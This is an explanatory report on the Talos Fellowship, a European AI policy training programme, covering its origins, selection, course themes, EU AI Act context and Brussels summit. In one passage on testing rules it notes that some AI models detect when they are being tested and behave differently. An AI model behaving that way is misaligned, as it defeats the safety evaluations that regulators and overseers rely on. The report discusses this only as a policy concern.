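# The Talos Fellowship: selection, training, Brussels summit and placements

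## What the fellowship is and where it came from

The Talos Fellowship is a training programme for people who want to work on artificial intelligence policy in Europe. The Talos Network, a non-profit, runs it twice a year. Fellows take AI Policy Fundamentals, an eight-week online course, and then attend the Brussels summit, a week spent meeting people who make or study AI policy. Many go on to a placement, four to six months of paid work at a think tank, public body or other host organisation. The training track consists of the course and the summit, while the placement track includes all three parts. Until 2024 the programme was called the EU Tech Policy Fellowship.

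Talos Network took applications for the spring 2026 cohort from 22 September to 25 October 2025. Its call set selection for December, after a written form, a test task and interviews. The course ran from 28 January to 18 March 2026, the summit from 21 to 27 March, and placements from April to October. Someone who applied on the first day and stayed until the end of a placement was therefore in the process for about thirteen months, though the early part leaves room for other work. Mason-Williams (2025), in *Israel Mason-Williams*, describes doing three months of the fellowship alongside a PhD.

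Earlier cohorts followed much the same sequence. The dates below are the ones organisers announced in advance. The 2022 dates come from Training for Good, the organisation that created the fellowship, the summer 2024 dates from the EU Tech Policy Fellowship's call, and the spring 2025 dates from Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024).

| Cohort | Applications closed | Online course | Brussels summit | Placements |
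|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 April 2022 | 18 July – 28 August | Week of 29 August or 5 September | September – December |
| Summer 2024 | 21 April 2024 | From July | 31 August – 6 September (provisional) | Until January 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | 13 October 2024 | 29 January – 19 March | 22 – 28 March | Four to six months |
| Spring 2026 | 25 October 2025 | 28 January – 18 March | 21 – 27 March | April – October |

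Talos also had a second intake in 2025, with placements beginning that October, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Applications for the second cohort of 2026 closed on 27 April. If Talos kept to its schedule of the previous two years, the call for spring 2027 closed in October 2026 and successful applicants are hearing back about now.

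Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) lists a Talos course from 10 September to 22 October 2026 and a Brussels summit from 3 to 9 October. These are the dates of the Policy Leaders Programme, which Talos began in 2026 for experienced professionals and runs separately from the fellowship.

### The law that fellows learn to work on

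The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are used in products like ChatGPT. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of its training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

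Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. This is the closest EU law comes to defining frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These developers must notify the European Commission and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering.

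The AI Office supervises these developers. It is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and call for changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As of December 2026, this part of the law is in operation. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. EU lawmakers postponed the obligations for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. That delay has attracted much attention, but it matters less to Talos because the chapter on frontier models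 stayed on schedule.

Three institutions make a law like this. The Commission drafts the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amend it, and both must approve the same final text. In practice, negotiators from all three settle the differences in closed meetings. More work follows once the law is finished, because it leaves a lot open. The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't explain in detail how. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of that detail, and the Commission adds its own guidelines.

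Think tanks can influence policy at both stages. Members of Parliament have small staffs and must vote on subjects far outside their training, so a clear briefing from somebody who understands the technology can have a lot of influence. Researchers at think tanks also answer the Commission's consultations and comment on drafts. Francesca Sheeka, for example, worked on the codes of practice at SaferAI, a non-profit, before she became EU tech policy lead at Talos, according to Conrad in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. Think tanks are also a practical choice because they can hire a junior researcher whenever they have the money, whereas permanent posts in the EU institutions usually require a formal competition that can take a year or more.

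### From Training for Good to Talos

Training for Good began in 2021. Its founders, Steve Thompson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Cillian Crosson, came through the incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, with a seed grant of $175,000. In their first year, before the fellowship, they ran six programmes in nine months, including a negotiation course and coaching for leaders in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* recounts that they dropped all six as less promising than what came after.

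The two fellowships that remained after this selection were the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains early-career journalists to cover AI, and the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Training for Good announced the latter in spring 2022 for a first cohort that July. It was smaller than today's programme. Fellows read for about four hours a week over six weeks and met weekly for an hour's discussion, then went to Brussels for a week of training. Some then took a placement of three to four months, while others got one month of support as they applied for jobs in the Commission or party politics. The subject was emerging technology, "especially AI and cybersecurity". When a reader asked whether synthetic biologists could apply, the organisers replied that they had left biological risks out of that round. Training for Good announced the programme as being for "EAs" (effective altruists), a label that Talos's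 later calls for applicants do not use.

In late 2023 the founders decided to give the fellowship its own organisation. Training for Good advertised for an executive director and a programme lead to launch "Talos Institute", and said that the fellowship would run twice a year from 2024. About 30 people had taken part by then, and the plan was to support at least as many again in 2024. Training for Good had commissioned an outside evaluation, which it expected to publish in early 2024, but it decided to double the programme before then, based on what it called initial indicators.

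The name comes from Greek myth, in which Talos was a bronze automaton that guarded Europa against pirates and invaders. The founders left the incoming director free to change it, but only the second word changed, from Institute to Network. The fellowship adopted the Talos name later. In spring 2024, the call for the summer cohort described the programme as a project of Talos but still called it the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. By 1 September 2024, Opportunities for Youth was advertising it as the "Talos Fellowship".

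Accounts of the separation differ slightly. The 2023 advertisement presented Talos as a new body leaving Training for Good, while Conrad describes Training for Good as having split into Talos and Tarbell, each with a budget above $1.5 million in 2024. Either way, the two surviving programmes ended up in separate organisations.

Conrad probably leads Talos now, but the evidence is a third party's profile rather than an announcement by Talos. Crosson stayed on as interim executive director. When Talos was raising money for 2025, Conrad, then talent lead, wrote in his appeal that Crosson was leaving to concentrate on Tarbell and that the search for a new chief executive was under way. Happenstance's *David Conrad*, a profile on a networking site with a note from June 2026, gives his title as managing director and describes him as leading the organisation.

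### Why the founders thought it would work

The case for the fellowship is that European rules affect how companies build and release frontier AI, so Brussels needs people who understand the technology, but capable people who would like to do this work have no obvious way in. On this argument, help at the very start of a career can get them in and change what they do for decades. In late 2023 Training for Good put the number of people working directly on catastrophic risks from AI at around 400 worldwide, and argued that someone who brings others into so small a field can achieve more than by working on the problem alone.

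The AI Act binds any developer that sells a frontier model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The founders wanted influence beyond the Act's legal reach. They expected to move between four and eight people into full-time AI governance jobs in 2023, and according to Charity Entrepreneurship they thought these people would help shape European policy and so influence regulation in the United States and Britain through a "Brussels Effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term, which covers two mechanisms: companies may apply EU standards everywhere because running two versions of a product is a nuisance, or other governments may copy the EU's laws. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, a fundraising appeal, claims that frontier developers are already adjusting their internal processes to European standards and that the Act has influenced some US state legislation.

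But in *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, a personal post, Chiara (apparently Chiara Gerosa, the fellowship's director at the time) suggested that the effect may be outdated. She argued that the EU's great success in exporting rules, the data protection law GDPR, came before governments treated AI as a matter of geopolitics. Europe may now be too small a market to make everyone follow its rules. She added that the EU has strong powers over the economy but weak ones over defence, so the more governments see AI as a security question, the more AI policy will move from Brussels to national capitals. Similarly, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that Europe's voice "seems increasingly silenced" when she introduced the AI Office's director in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla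 Sioli* (2025).

These doubts weaken the ambitious claim, that EU rules have influence outside the EU, much more than the modest claim that they have influence inside it. Influence outside the EU is still an assumption. Inside the EU it is secure, because the AI Office can demand safety tests from an American developer whether or not the US ever passes a similar law. The developer could instead release a model late in Europe or not at all, but nobody knows yet how often companies would accept that loss.

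The second link joins two claims, that Europe is short of expertise and that good candidates remain outside the field. Support for the first is easy to find. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argue that Europe's ambitions for AI will come to little without the right people. Their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, hosts Talos fellows, though they most want the AI Office to hire scientists, who are only some of the people the fellowship trains. The second claim rests mainly on the founders' own impression. In 2022 they wrote that many strong candidates never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked application skills, contacts or confidence, and that others could not afford the time off to explore. This is plausible, but the founders offered no figures to support it.

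Talos has since revised this diagnosis, at least implicitly. The founders aimed the fellowship at graduates and students close to finishing their degrees. Talos bases its Policy Leaders Programme on conversations with host organisations, which it says are badly short of experienced people. In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network also complained of too few organisations as well as too few people. It is now testing an incubation track inside the fellowship for participants who want to found new policy groups, and plans a standalone version for February 2027. If there are too few organisations to employ the people Talos trains, training more of them can only help so much, and the founders' original reasoning left out the need for more organisations.

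The value of the whole programme depends on its claim about careers. In 2022 the founders believed that by helping people at a "first inflection point", they "may be able to" change their impact over time. Testing this requires estimating what fellows would have done without the programme, so the founders measured themselves by career changes adjusted for that. But this measure takes a year or more to produce results, and in 2023 they had little reliable data. Two years later Talos was still working on how to measure its impact. Talos Network's *Request for Proposals*, issued ahead of its planned expansion in 2026, sought a consultant to evaluate its impact to date and set up systems for tracking results.

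A second counterfactual is who else would have got the job. A reader of Talos's fundraising appeal pointed out that its list of uncertainties left out the biggest one, whether fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than the people who would have been hired instead. A fellow's career may change completely while the think tank that hires them gets a researcher about as good as the one it would have found anyway. The objection is weaker when a placement creates a post that would not otherwise exist, and stronger when the fellow goes on to win an ordinary job against other qualified applicants.

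## Who can apply and how fellows are chosen

For spring 2026, Talos Network asked that applicants be EU citizens with an undergraduate degree. It also asked for expertise in AI and a deep interest in its effects on society, the drive to do good work under pressure, and skill at explaining complicated ideas to different audiences.

An undergraduate degree is the only criterion that comes close to a firm requirement. Talos accepts graduates of any subject, with particular interest in machine learning and public policy, and many of its fellows hold a master's degree or a PhD. It has a "strong preference" for EU citizens but does not require citizenship. People who miss any criterion, including the degree, are invited to apply anyway and explain what they would bring. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's advertisement for the following cohort said applicants "must have completed an undergraduate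 degree", but an AI wrote that summary, and the "must" may not be Talos's. A student a year short of graduating would probably do better to wait.

The word "expert" is new. For spring 2025, Talos wanted applicants with a deep interest in AI. In 2022, Training for Good treated a technical background as a plus and offered extra reading to people without one. Talos probably uses the word loosely, since it still welcomes public policy graduates.

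### Why citizenship matters

Training for Good admitted only EU citizens in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 EU citizenship became a preference rather than a requirement. For that summer's cohort, the organisers would accept, in exceptional circumstances, people who wanted technology policy careers in other influential places, such as Britain or the United States. For spring 2025, Talos would instead consider exceptional candidates from outside the EU if they had at least three years of relevant experience, according to *Talos Fellowship* (Ogar, 2024). Its spring 2026 call dropped the three-year threshold but kept the strong preference for EU citizens.

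Talos's reason is that many of the most important roles in EU institutions are open only to EU citizens. If anything, this understates the restriction. Under Article 28 of the EU Staff Regulations, an official must be a national of a member state unless the appointing authority makes an exception. The same condition applies to temporary and contract staff, and to accredited assistants to members of the European Parliament. The AI Office is therefore more or less closed to non-EU citizens, however well they do in the fellowship.

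Think tanks, however, host most of the placements and can hire anyone immigration law allows. Some former fellows work at Britain's AI Security Institute, where an EU passport is no advantage. So the staff rules justify a preference, but not really a ban. The ban made more sense in the early cohorts, when one of the two tracks existed to help people apply for jobs in the Commission and party politics.

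In its notice for spring 2025, Opportunities for Youth reported that Talos could not sponsor visas for placements. Fellows without the right to work in the host's country would have had to arrange it themselves for a job lasting four to six months.

### The four stages

Applicants for spring 2026 who completed every stage spent at most about five hours on the process, not counting work on their CVs. Those whom Talos rejected based on the application form spent less than an hour. The process has grown since 2022, but by less than the number of applicants.

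| | 2022 | 2023 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written form | Yes | Yes | Under 60 minutes |
| Test tasks | 1–2 hours | Some small tasks, then a 2-hour task and personality test | About 90 minutes |
| Automated interview | No | No | About 30 minutes |
| Interview with the organisers | 30–60 minutes, together with the host | 30–60 minutes, together with the host | Under 60 minutes |
| Separate interview with a host | No | No | Under 60 minutes, if needed |

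The application form requires a CV and some short essays. These are a quick way to shorten a long list of applicants, but they are probably the weakest evidence in the process. A CV favours people who already have the credentials and contacts that the fellowship is supposed to supply. The essays ought to correct for this, but they are less informative than they were in 2022 because a chatbot can now write a good answer about why somebody wants to work in AI policy.

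Shortlisted applicants then do a test task, which Talos calls a work sample. If the task resembles think tank work, it shows whether a person can quickly grasp the main points of an unfamiliar subject and write about them clearly. A 90-minute exercise can't show whether they would keep a research project going for five months. Unless someone watches applicants do the task, Talos also can't know how much of the work is their own. That may matter less than it seems, because fellows will have the same AI tools on the job.

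The automated interview comes at the same stage. In such interviews, candidates usually answer set questions without a live interviewer. This makes their answers easy to compare and saves 50 hours of staff time for every 100 people on the shortlist. However, it is a poor test of conversation, which is a large part of policy work in Brussels.

The live interview partly makes up for that. A member of the Talos team asks general and situational questions. For the situational ones, the interviewer describes a problem in technology policy and the candidate says what they would do. The interviewer can push back on a weak answer, so an applicant who has merely rehearsed is more likely to struggle here, although candidates are still only describing what they would do.

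Talos makes its offers after this conversation. A host may then interview a fellow, but only to decide on a placement. In 2022 and 2023, the host joined Training for Good in the final interview. Talos can now admit a promising person whom no host currently needs, because the two decisions are separate, but a fellow may accept a place without knowing whether a placement will follow.

The 2023 process was the slowest. Training for Good closed applications on 11 December 2022 and expected to finish in early March, about twelve weeks later. It was looking for "grit", among other things, which may be why it included a personality test. Talos had dropped the test by spring 2026, which seems a small loss, since applicants can usually guess which answers sound persistent.

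None of these stages measures what an applicant would do without the fellowship. The applicants who do best on the test task and interview are also the most likely to find a think tank job on their own. If Talos takes the twenty strongest, it will get an excellent cohort but may change few careers. An engineer who does slightly worse but would otherwise stay in industry could be a better choice. Interviewers can ask about other plans, but applicants have good reason not to answer candidly. Talos's interest in machine learning graduates helps here. They have well-paid alternatives outside policy, so it is more believable that the programme brought them into the field.

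### How many get in

In an appeal for donations written after applications for spring 2025 had closed, Talos Network (2024) reported nearly 1,000 applications, up from 32 in 2022. Mason-Williams (2025), in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, wrote that Talos had chosen him as one of 20 fellows from "thousands of applicants" for spring 2025. "Thousands" is almost certainly an exaggeration, since Talos could count the applications and had every incentive to make demand look high.

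The figure of 20 places is more credible, because in the same appeal Talos planned for 35 to 40 fellows across its next two cohorts, or just under 20 in each. On these numbers, about one applicant in fifty got a place. About 30 people took part in 2022 and 2023 combined. If half of them were in the first cohort, in 2022, nearly one in two applicants to that cohort got in.

A well-qualified EU citizen probably has a better chance of getting in than the 2% acceptance rate suggests. The spring 2025 call appeared on websites that advertise opportunities to young people worldwide, and the form took only about an hour. Many of the 1,000 applicants may therefore have been people outside the EU with little relevant experience, whom Talos was unlikely to accept. Nobody can calculate the odds for applicants who met the main criteria without knowing how many did.

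### Three applicants

An Italian who has just finished a degree in machine learning meets every formal condition for the fellowship, can take a placement anywhere in the EU without a permit, and can apply to the AI Office afterwards. Talos is keen on people like her, and in its 2024 appeal it cited its record of moving technical people into governance as a reason to donate. Her weak point would probably be policy. She would have to convince an interviewer that she could explain a safety test in ten minutes to a member of Parliament who has never trained a model.

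In 2022 and 2023, Training for Good would have turned away a British civil servant with four years' experience. For spring 2025, he would have passed the three-year threshold if Talos considered his work relevant. It would probably have counted online safety as relevant, but not fisheries. For spring 2026, he could have applied only under the general invitation to people who miss a criterion.

Even if Talos accepts him, he has had no automatic right to work in Belgium since Brexit. He can attend the training track because he can visit Brussels for a week without a visa, but he would need permission to work for a placement there. He wouldn't need it for a placement in London, and Talos Network's 2025 appeal lists the Ada Lovelace Institute there among the organisations where it funds placements. With an Irish passport, he could work in Brussels without permission and would also be eligible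 to work at the Commission.

The third applicant is a German official with fifteen years' experience. Talos states no upper limit on experience for the fellowship, so he could apply, but the fellowship is for people at the start of their careers and he would be competing for junior research posts. Talos created the Policy Leaders Programme for people like him.

### The Policy Leaders Programme

When Talos announced the programme in November 2025, it was for people with at least ten years' experience. Talos argued that such people could move straight into senior positions or found new organisations, but face particular obstacles to changing jobs mid-career. For autumn 2026, Opportunities for Youth lists a placement track for professionals with at least eight years' experience who want to move into AI governance, and a training track for those with at least twelve who want to bring AI governance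 into their current jobs.

The track without a placement requires more experience. This is probably because people who stay in their jobs must already be senior enough to influence what their employer does, while those who change jobs can learn a new field during a year of full-time work.

Participants take an online bootcamp and attend a summit in Brussels. In 2026 the bootcamp met on seven Thursdays and took about ten hours a week, so that people could do it alongside a full-time job. The summit took place before the bootcamp ended, whereas in the fellowship it comes after the training. Talos reimburses the cost of attending. The programme also offers individual mentoring, career coaching, money for conferences, help with office space and access to Talos's alumni.

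Those on the placement track then spend twelve months at an organisation that works on AI. They earn €5,000 a month in Brussels, and Talos adjusts this for the cost of living in other cities. That is €60,000 a year, but Talos told donors in its 2025 appeal that €50,000 would fund a twelve-month senior placement. Talos may have raised the pay since then, or it may expect hosts to cover part of it.

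The German official, with fifteen years of experience, qualifies for both tracks. If he works on industrial policy in a ministry, for example, and expects to stay, the training track would take him away for one week and require about ten hours in each of the other weeks. The placement track would suit him if he wants to leave government or can get a year's leave. For a senior official, €5,000 a month could easily be a pay cut, particularly if it is before tax.

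The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* gives the deadline as "2026-12-06", or 6 December 2026. The bootcamp began in September, so the day and month were probably swapped and the real deadline was 12 June. Talos can confirm the next deadline.

The evidence that employers lack senior people is thin, and comes mainly from Talos's early conversations with host organisations. Talos reported these conversations while raising money for senior placements, and hosts had little reason to turn down an experienced colleague whose salary someone else would help pay. To its credit, Talos listed the question among its uncertainties, called the idea "still untested", and said that senior people might have less impact than it expected.

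There is stronger evidence for the shortage than these conversations. Very few people worked on catastrophic risks from AI ten years ago, so hardly anyone can now have ten years' experience of it, and new think tanks need managers as well as researchers. It is uncertain whether experience from other fields is a good substitute. The German official knows how a ministry reaches a decision and whom to call about it, which a recent graduate would take years to learn, but he may know very little about frontier AI, and the seven Thursday sessions will only partly fill that gap.

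Finding out does not cost much. Talos budgeted €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, so a senior one costs 25% more per month at €50,000 a year and 50% more at €60,000. Someone who can lead a team would not have to be exceptional to justify the difference. In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network wrote that the programme was "scaling after a strong first pilot", but gave no figures for where the participants had gone. Anyone who started a twelve-month placement after the autumn bootcamp will not finish until late 2027.

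## What the online course and the Brussels summit teach

Fellows take AI Policy Fundamentals from home over eight weeks. Each week they read about one theme, discuss it online with their cohort and hear from a guest speaker. Mason-Williams recalls that the spring 2025 guests included Lennart Heim of RAND, who works on governing AI through the chips it needs, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

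The best guide to the workload is the 2023 programme, for which Training for Good planned about four hours of reading, an hour of discussion and a guest lecture each week. If the lecture takes an hour, the current course comes to about 48 hours, plus time for the policy brief. A European university would award about two credits for that much work, out of 60 in a full year. That is enough time to learn the vocabulary and the main disputes, but not to become an expert on the AI Act.

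Fellows also discuss the news. Shortly before the spring 2025 course began, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. Mason-Williams's cohort debated what R1 meant for AI financing and the pace of progress.

During the programme, each fellow writes a policy brief, a short paper that describes a problem and recommends what officials should do about it. Fellows choose their own topics, and Talos says it publishes the briefs at the end. For someone with no record in policy, the brief may be the most useful thing to come out of the course, because a think tank can read it before deciding whether to hire them.

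Mason-Williams's later paper, *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance*, gives an idea of what a technical fellow can contribute, although he wrote it for a machine learning workshop and not as his brief. He argues that weak research standards are the biggest obstacle to good AI policy. Economics, psychology and cancer biology have had crises in which researchers could not reproduce published results, and policies that relied on such results wasted money or did harm. He proposes that AI researchers register their methods before running an experiment, use adequate samples and significance tests, and publish negative results. A policy brief would also need to say who should act. For example, he could ask the AI Office to make developers register their safety tests in advance, so that they could not quietly drop the ones a model failed.

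### The weekly themes

Talos Network listed seven weekly themes for spring 2026, with a sample reading for each. It gave no theme for the eighth week, which fellows may spend finishing their briefs.

The course opens with how capable AI will become and which risks governments should prepare for. The sample reading is *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk by Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board. She also published it as an essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in June 2025. Toner asks how far current methods can go, how much AI can speed up AI research, and whether future systems will still be tools. She leaves aside predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

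On the first, she observes that a decade of progress came from many small and medium improvements, so it could continue without a breakthrough. But models still made things up, were overconfident and could not learn on the job as an employee does. She uses one chart to show how much people can disagree about the same evidence. The evaluator METR had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Some people extrapolated that AI would complete month-long tasks by 2030, while others pointed out that METR required only a 50% success rate and tested only isolated software and reasoning problems.

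Toner's second question shows how quickly a reading list goes out of date. In mid-2025 she could cite a Google system that had sped up the training of a Gemini model by about 1%. By November 2026, METR had estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

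In the second week, fellows compare how the EU, the United States and China regulate AI, and consider whether laws should state broad principles or detailed rules. The third week covers the EU's older digital laws. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Digital Markets Act restricts how dominant technology companies treat their competitors and users. These laws help explain the AI Act, which similarly requires companies with frontier models to assess their own systemic risks and has the Commission check their work.

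The sample reading for that third week would fit better in the fourth, on infrastructure and industrial strategy, because it is about building AI in Europe. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Programme directors would fund outside researchers, on the model of the American defence research agency ARPA, while in-house teams did the work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. Member countries would keep ultimate control. Besides EU states, the first members could include Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

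The case for spending so much is that Europe will struggle to oversee an industry located almost entirely elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the report, says the EU's existing AI Factories are too small to compete. It puts the maximum computing investment in each at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 leading chips, when OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000. It also cites DeepSeek as evidence that the richest developer does not always win, which suggests Europe has a chance but also weakens the case for spending €30 billion.

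*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and three existing projects labelled "CERN for AI". Some would test models and others would build them. The post argues that a new European lab would remain two or three generations behind unless the leading developers paused. By contrast, *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary on the news site Science|Business, argues that the Commission's own plans are too modest. A fellow who read only the original proposal would know its governance structure in detail but might miss the more basic dispute over the laboratory's purpose.

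The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, the reading for the fourth week, takes a less centralised approach. It includes "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and measures to make more data available for training. It also announced RAISE, a body to support the use of AI in science. In its *RAISE the bar submission*, the Centre for Future Generations says it thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. The policy question is whether Europe can catch up by giving companies and universities better resources, or needs to build frontier models itself. The Commission is also considering the second option, and its AI Office has convened experts on how to build European frontier capabilities, according to its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

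Geopolitics and national security come next. Fellows consider whether export controls, such as American limits on selling advanced chips to China, reduce the risks from AI or mainly help one country stay ahead of another. The sample reading, a Carnegie Endowment paper called *The EU's AI Power Play*, is about how far the EU should loosen its rules to compete.

The sixth week covers those who influence AI from outside national governments, including companies, campaign groups, international organisations and standards bodies, which can decide what a law requires in practice. *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act*, a 2023 recruitment post for the fellowship, named the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC as places where people with technical backgrounds could make a difference on the AI Act.

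The reading for that week is *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (2024), in which Claire Dennis and colleagues assess nine policy areas by asking whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could move to escape the rules, whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. They find a strong case for international cooperation on testing models and monitoring incidents, and a weaker or mixed one for data privacy and reducing bias. The comparison is useful for people who might otherwise assume that every AI problem needs a treaty.

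From summer 2024, Talos offered a specialisation in the EU's role in international AI governance. Fellows who took it had different weekly readings and activities, but stayed in the same cohort and discussed them with everyone else. Applicants for the spring 2025 cohort could also choose it. In September 2024, Ogar described it as including assignments and an optional placement with an organisation working internationally. Talos no longer offers the specialisation in its spring 2026 call, but all fellows now cover some of the same material in the fifth and sixth weeks.

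The last listed theme covers economic growth, jobs and the concentration of economic power. In the sample reading, a 2025 *Harvard Gazette* article, David Deming and colleagues describe an American job market that was unusually stable from 1990 to 2017 and has changed faster since 2019. Retail sales jobs fell while science and engineering jobs grew. It is hard to tell how much of this AI caused, because the pandemic came in the same period and most of the change came before capable AI agents. Policymakers therefore have to decide whether to prepare for large job losses before statistics can confirm them.

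### Principles, rules and the duty to test

To illustrate the second week's reading, suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help criminals break into computer networks, and the law requires the developer to test it first.

A principle might require only that developers test adequately for serious risks, leaving them to choose the tests and justify them to the regulator. A rule would specify the tests, such as particular hacking exercises and a set number of hours of attacks by outside experts, and forbid release above a certain score. The developer would know exactly what to do, and an official could check compliance.

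A model could be harmless on every listed exercise but unusually good at sabotaging industrial machinery, which the list omits. The developer would have complied with the rule, but under the principle the regulator could argue that a competent developer would have checked for this ability. The regulator would need staff who can win that argument against the developer's own researchers, and the developer cannot be sure beforehand how much testing is enough. Fixed tests have another problem, which Toner raises: some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If a law names one public test for years, developers may end up training models that recognise it.

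In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) treat the choice between principles and rules as a matter of degree. For each requirement, they ask how specific it should be and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model testing. They advise starting with principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as regulators learn what works.

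The AI Act roughly follows this approach. It sets a general duty to test and leaves the detail to the code of practice and the developers. It also has at least one hard rule, the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Anyone can apply that threshold, but a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently would fall below it, so the Commission can also designate models under the threshold. Applying principles is harder for a regulator's staff than applying rules, which is a better argument for training people than the general complaint that Europe lacks talent.

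Fellows study the AI Act mainly in this comparison of regulatory approaches, and again in the fourth week as background to industrial policy. No week is devoted to it alone. At the summit, fellows can hear from the AI Office, as the spring 2025 cohort did.

### What has changed since 2022

Training for Good's draft curriculum for the first cohort allowed about 60 hours across the reading group and the training in Brussels. It included 36 hours (60%) on AI governance and 12 hours each on EU policymaking and cybersecurity. The reading group took about five hours a week for six weeks, so roughly half of the 60 hours must have been for Brussels.

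| Subject | 2022 draft | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risks from advanced AI | Yes | Week 1 |
| Discriminatory algorithms and recommender systems | Yes | No separate theme |
| How the EU makes laws | About 12 hours, with the AI Act as a case study | No separate theme in the course |
| Cybersecurity | About 12 hours | No separate theme |
| Competition | EU competition law | Weeks 3 and 7 |
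| Chips and European autonomy | Yes | Weeks 4 and 5 |
| Regulation in the US and China | Not listed | Week 2 |
| Standards bodies and international organisations | Not listed | Week 6 |
| Jobs and economic growth | Not listed | Week 7 |

The course now covers more AI topics and has less room for related technologies, though a subject without its own week may still appear in the readings. Most of the additions are sensible, since in 2022 the AI Act was unfinished and Europe was putting much less effort into an industrial strategy for AI. Dropping cybersecurity is harder to justify. Developers of the most capable models must now protect them from theft, and CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) includes cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks people fear from AI.

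The course has changed how it treats present-day harms, which may affect whether fellows hear from critics of the focus on catastrophe. CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside* summarises an article in which Toner and Zachary Arnold describe two camps, "doomers" who worry about existential threats and "ethicists" who worry about surveillance and unfair labour practices. The 2022 draft covered the ethicists' concerns separately, alongside the long-term risks. In 2026 the first week is about advanced AI and systemic risks. Later weeks cover jobs and corporate power, but none is mainly about discrimination or surveillance.

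Other critics doubt that the catastrophe will happen. Toner recommends the paper in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and she cites the similar view of Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher. She calls this view a very reasonable starting point because it describes most technology and nearly all the AI systems of the time. She then explains that it may stop being true because developers do not understand their models part by part, as a phone maker understands a phone, and have strong commercial reasons to make AI more autonomous.

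So fellows learn the sceptics' argument from a writer who doubts its conclusion. None of the seven sample readings is by a prominent sceptic. The full reading list is longer, and guests such as von Thun bring other priorities. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's own paper would be a good addition to the first week. Many people in Brussels share their view, and a fellow who has read only a summary of it will be poorly prepared to argue with them.

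### The week in Brussels

In 2026 the summit began three days after the course ended. In its call, Talos promised talks on designing, communicating and implementing policy, question-and-answer sessions and networking with experts, and role-playing workshops. In a role play of the closed negotiations between the Commission, Parliament and Council, for example, fellows would have to decide which part of a proposal to give up to save the rest, a skill that is difficult to learn from reading.

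Mason-Williams says his spring 2025 cohort heard from people at the AI Office and at DG Connect, the Commission department that includes the office. Speakers also came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI and has since made a grant to Talos, and from what he calls the "Centre for Democracy", probably the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Workshops covered the EU policy cycle, pitching a new policy and strategic communication. The week ended with drinks on Place du Luxembourg, the square outside the European Parliament where its staff traditionally gather.

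The drinks are probably more useful than they sound. Talos Network argues that much knowledge in AI policy is tacit and changes quickly, and people are more likely to explain over a beer which official is open to an idea, or why a proposal failed, than to write it down. The workshops also complement the policy brief, since a fellow who has spent weeks on a careful argument about model testing may have only two minutes to explain it to an assistant to a member of Parliament.

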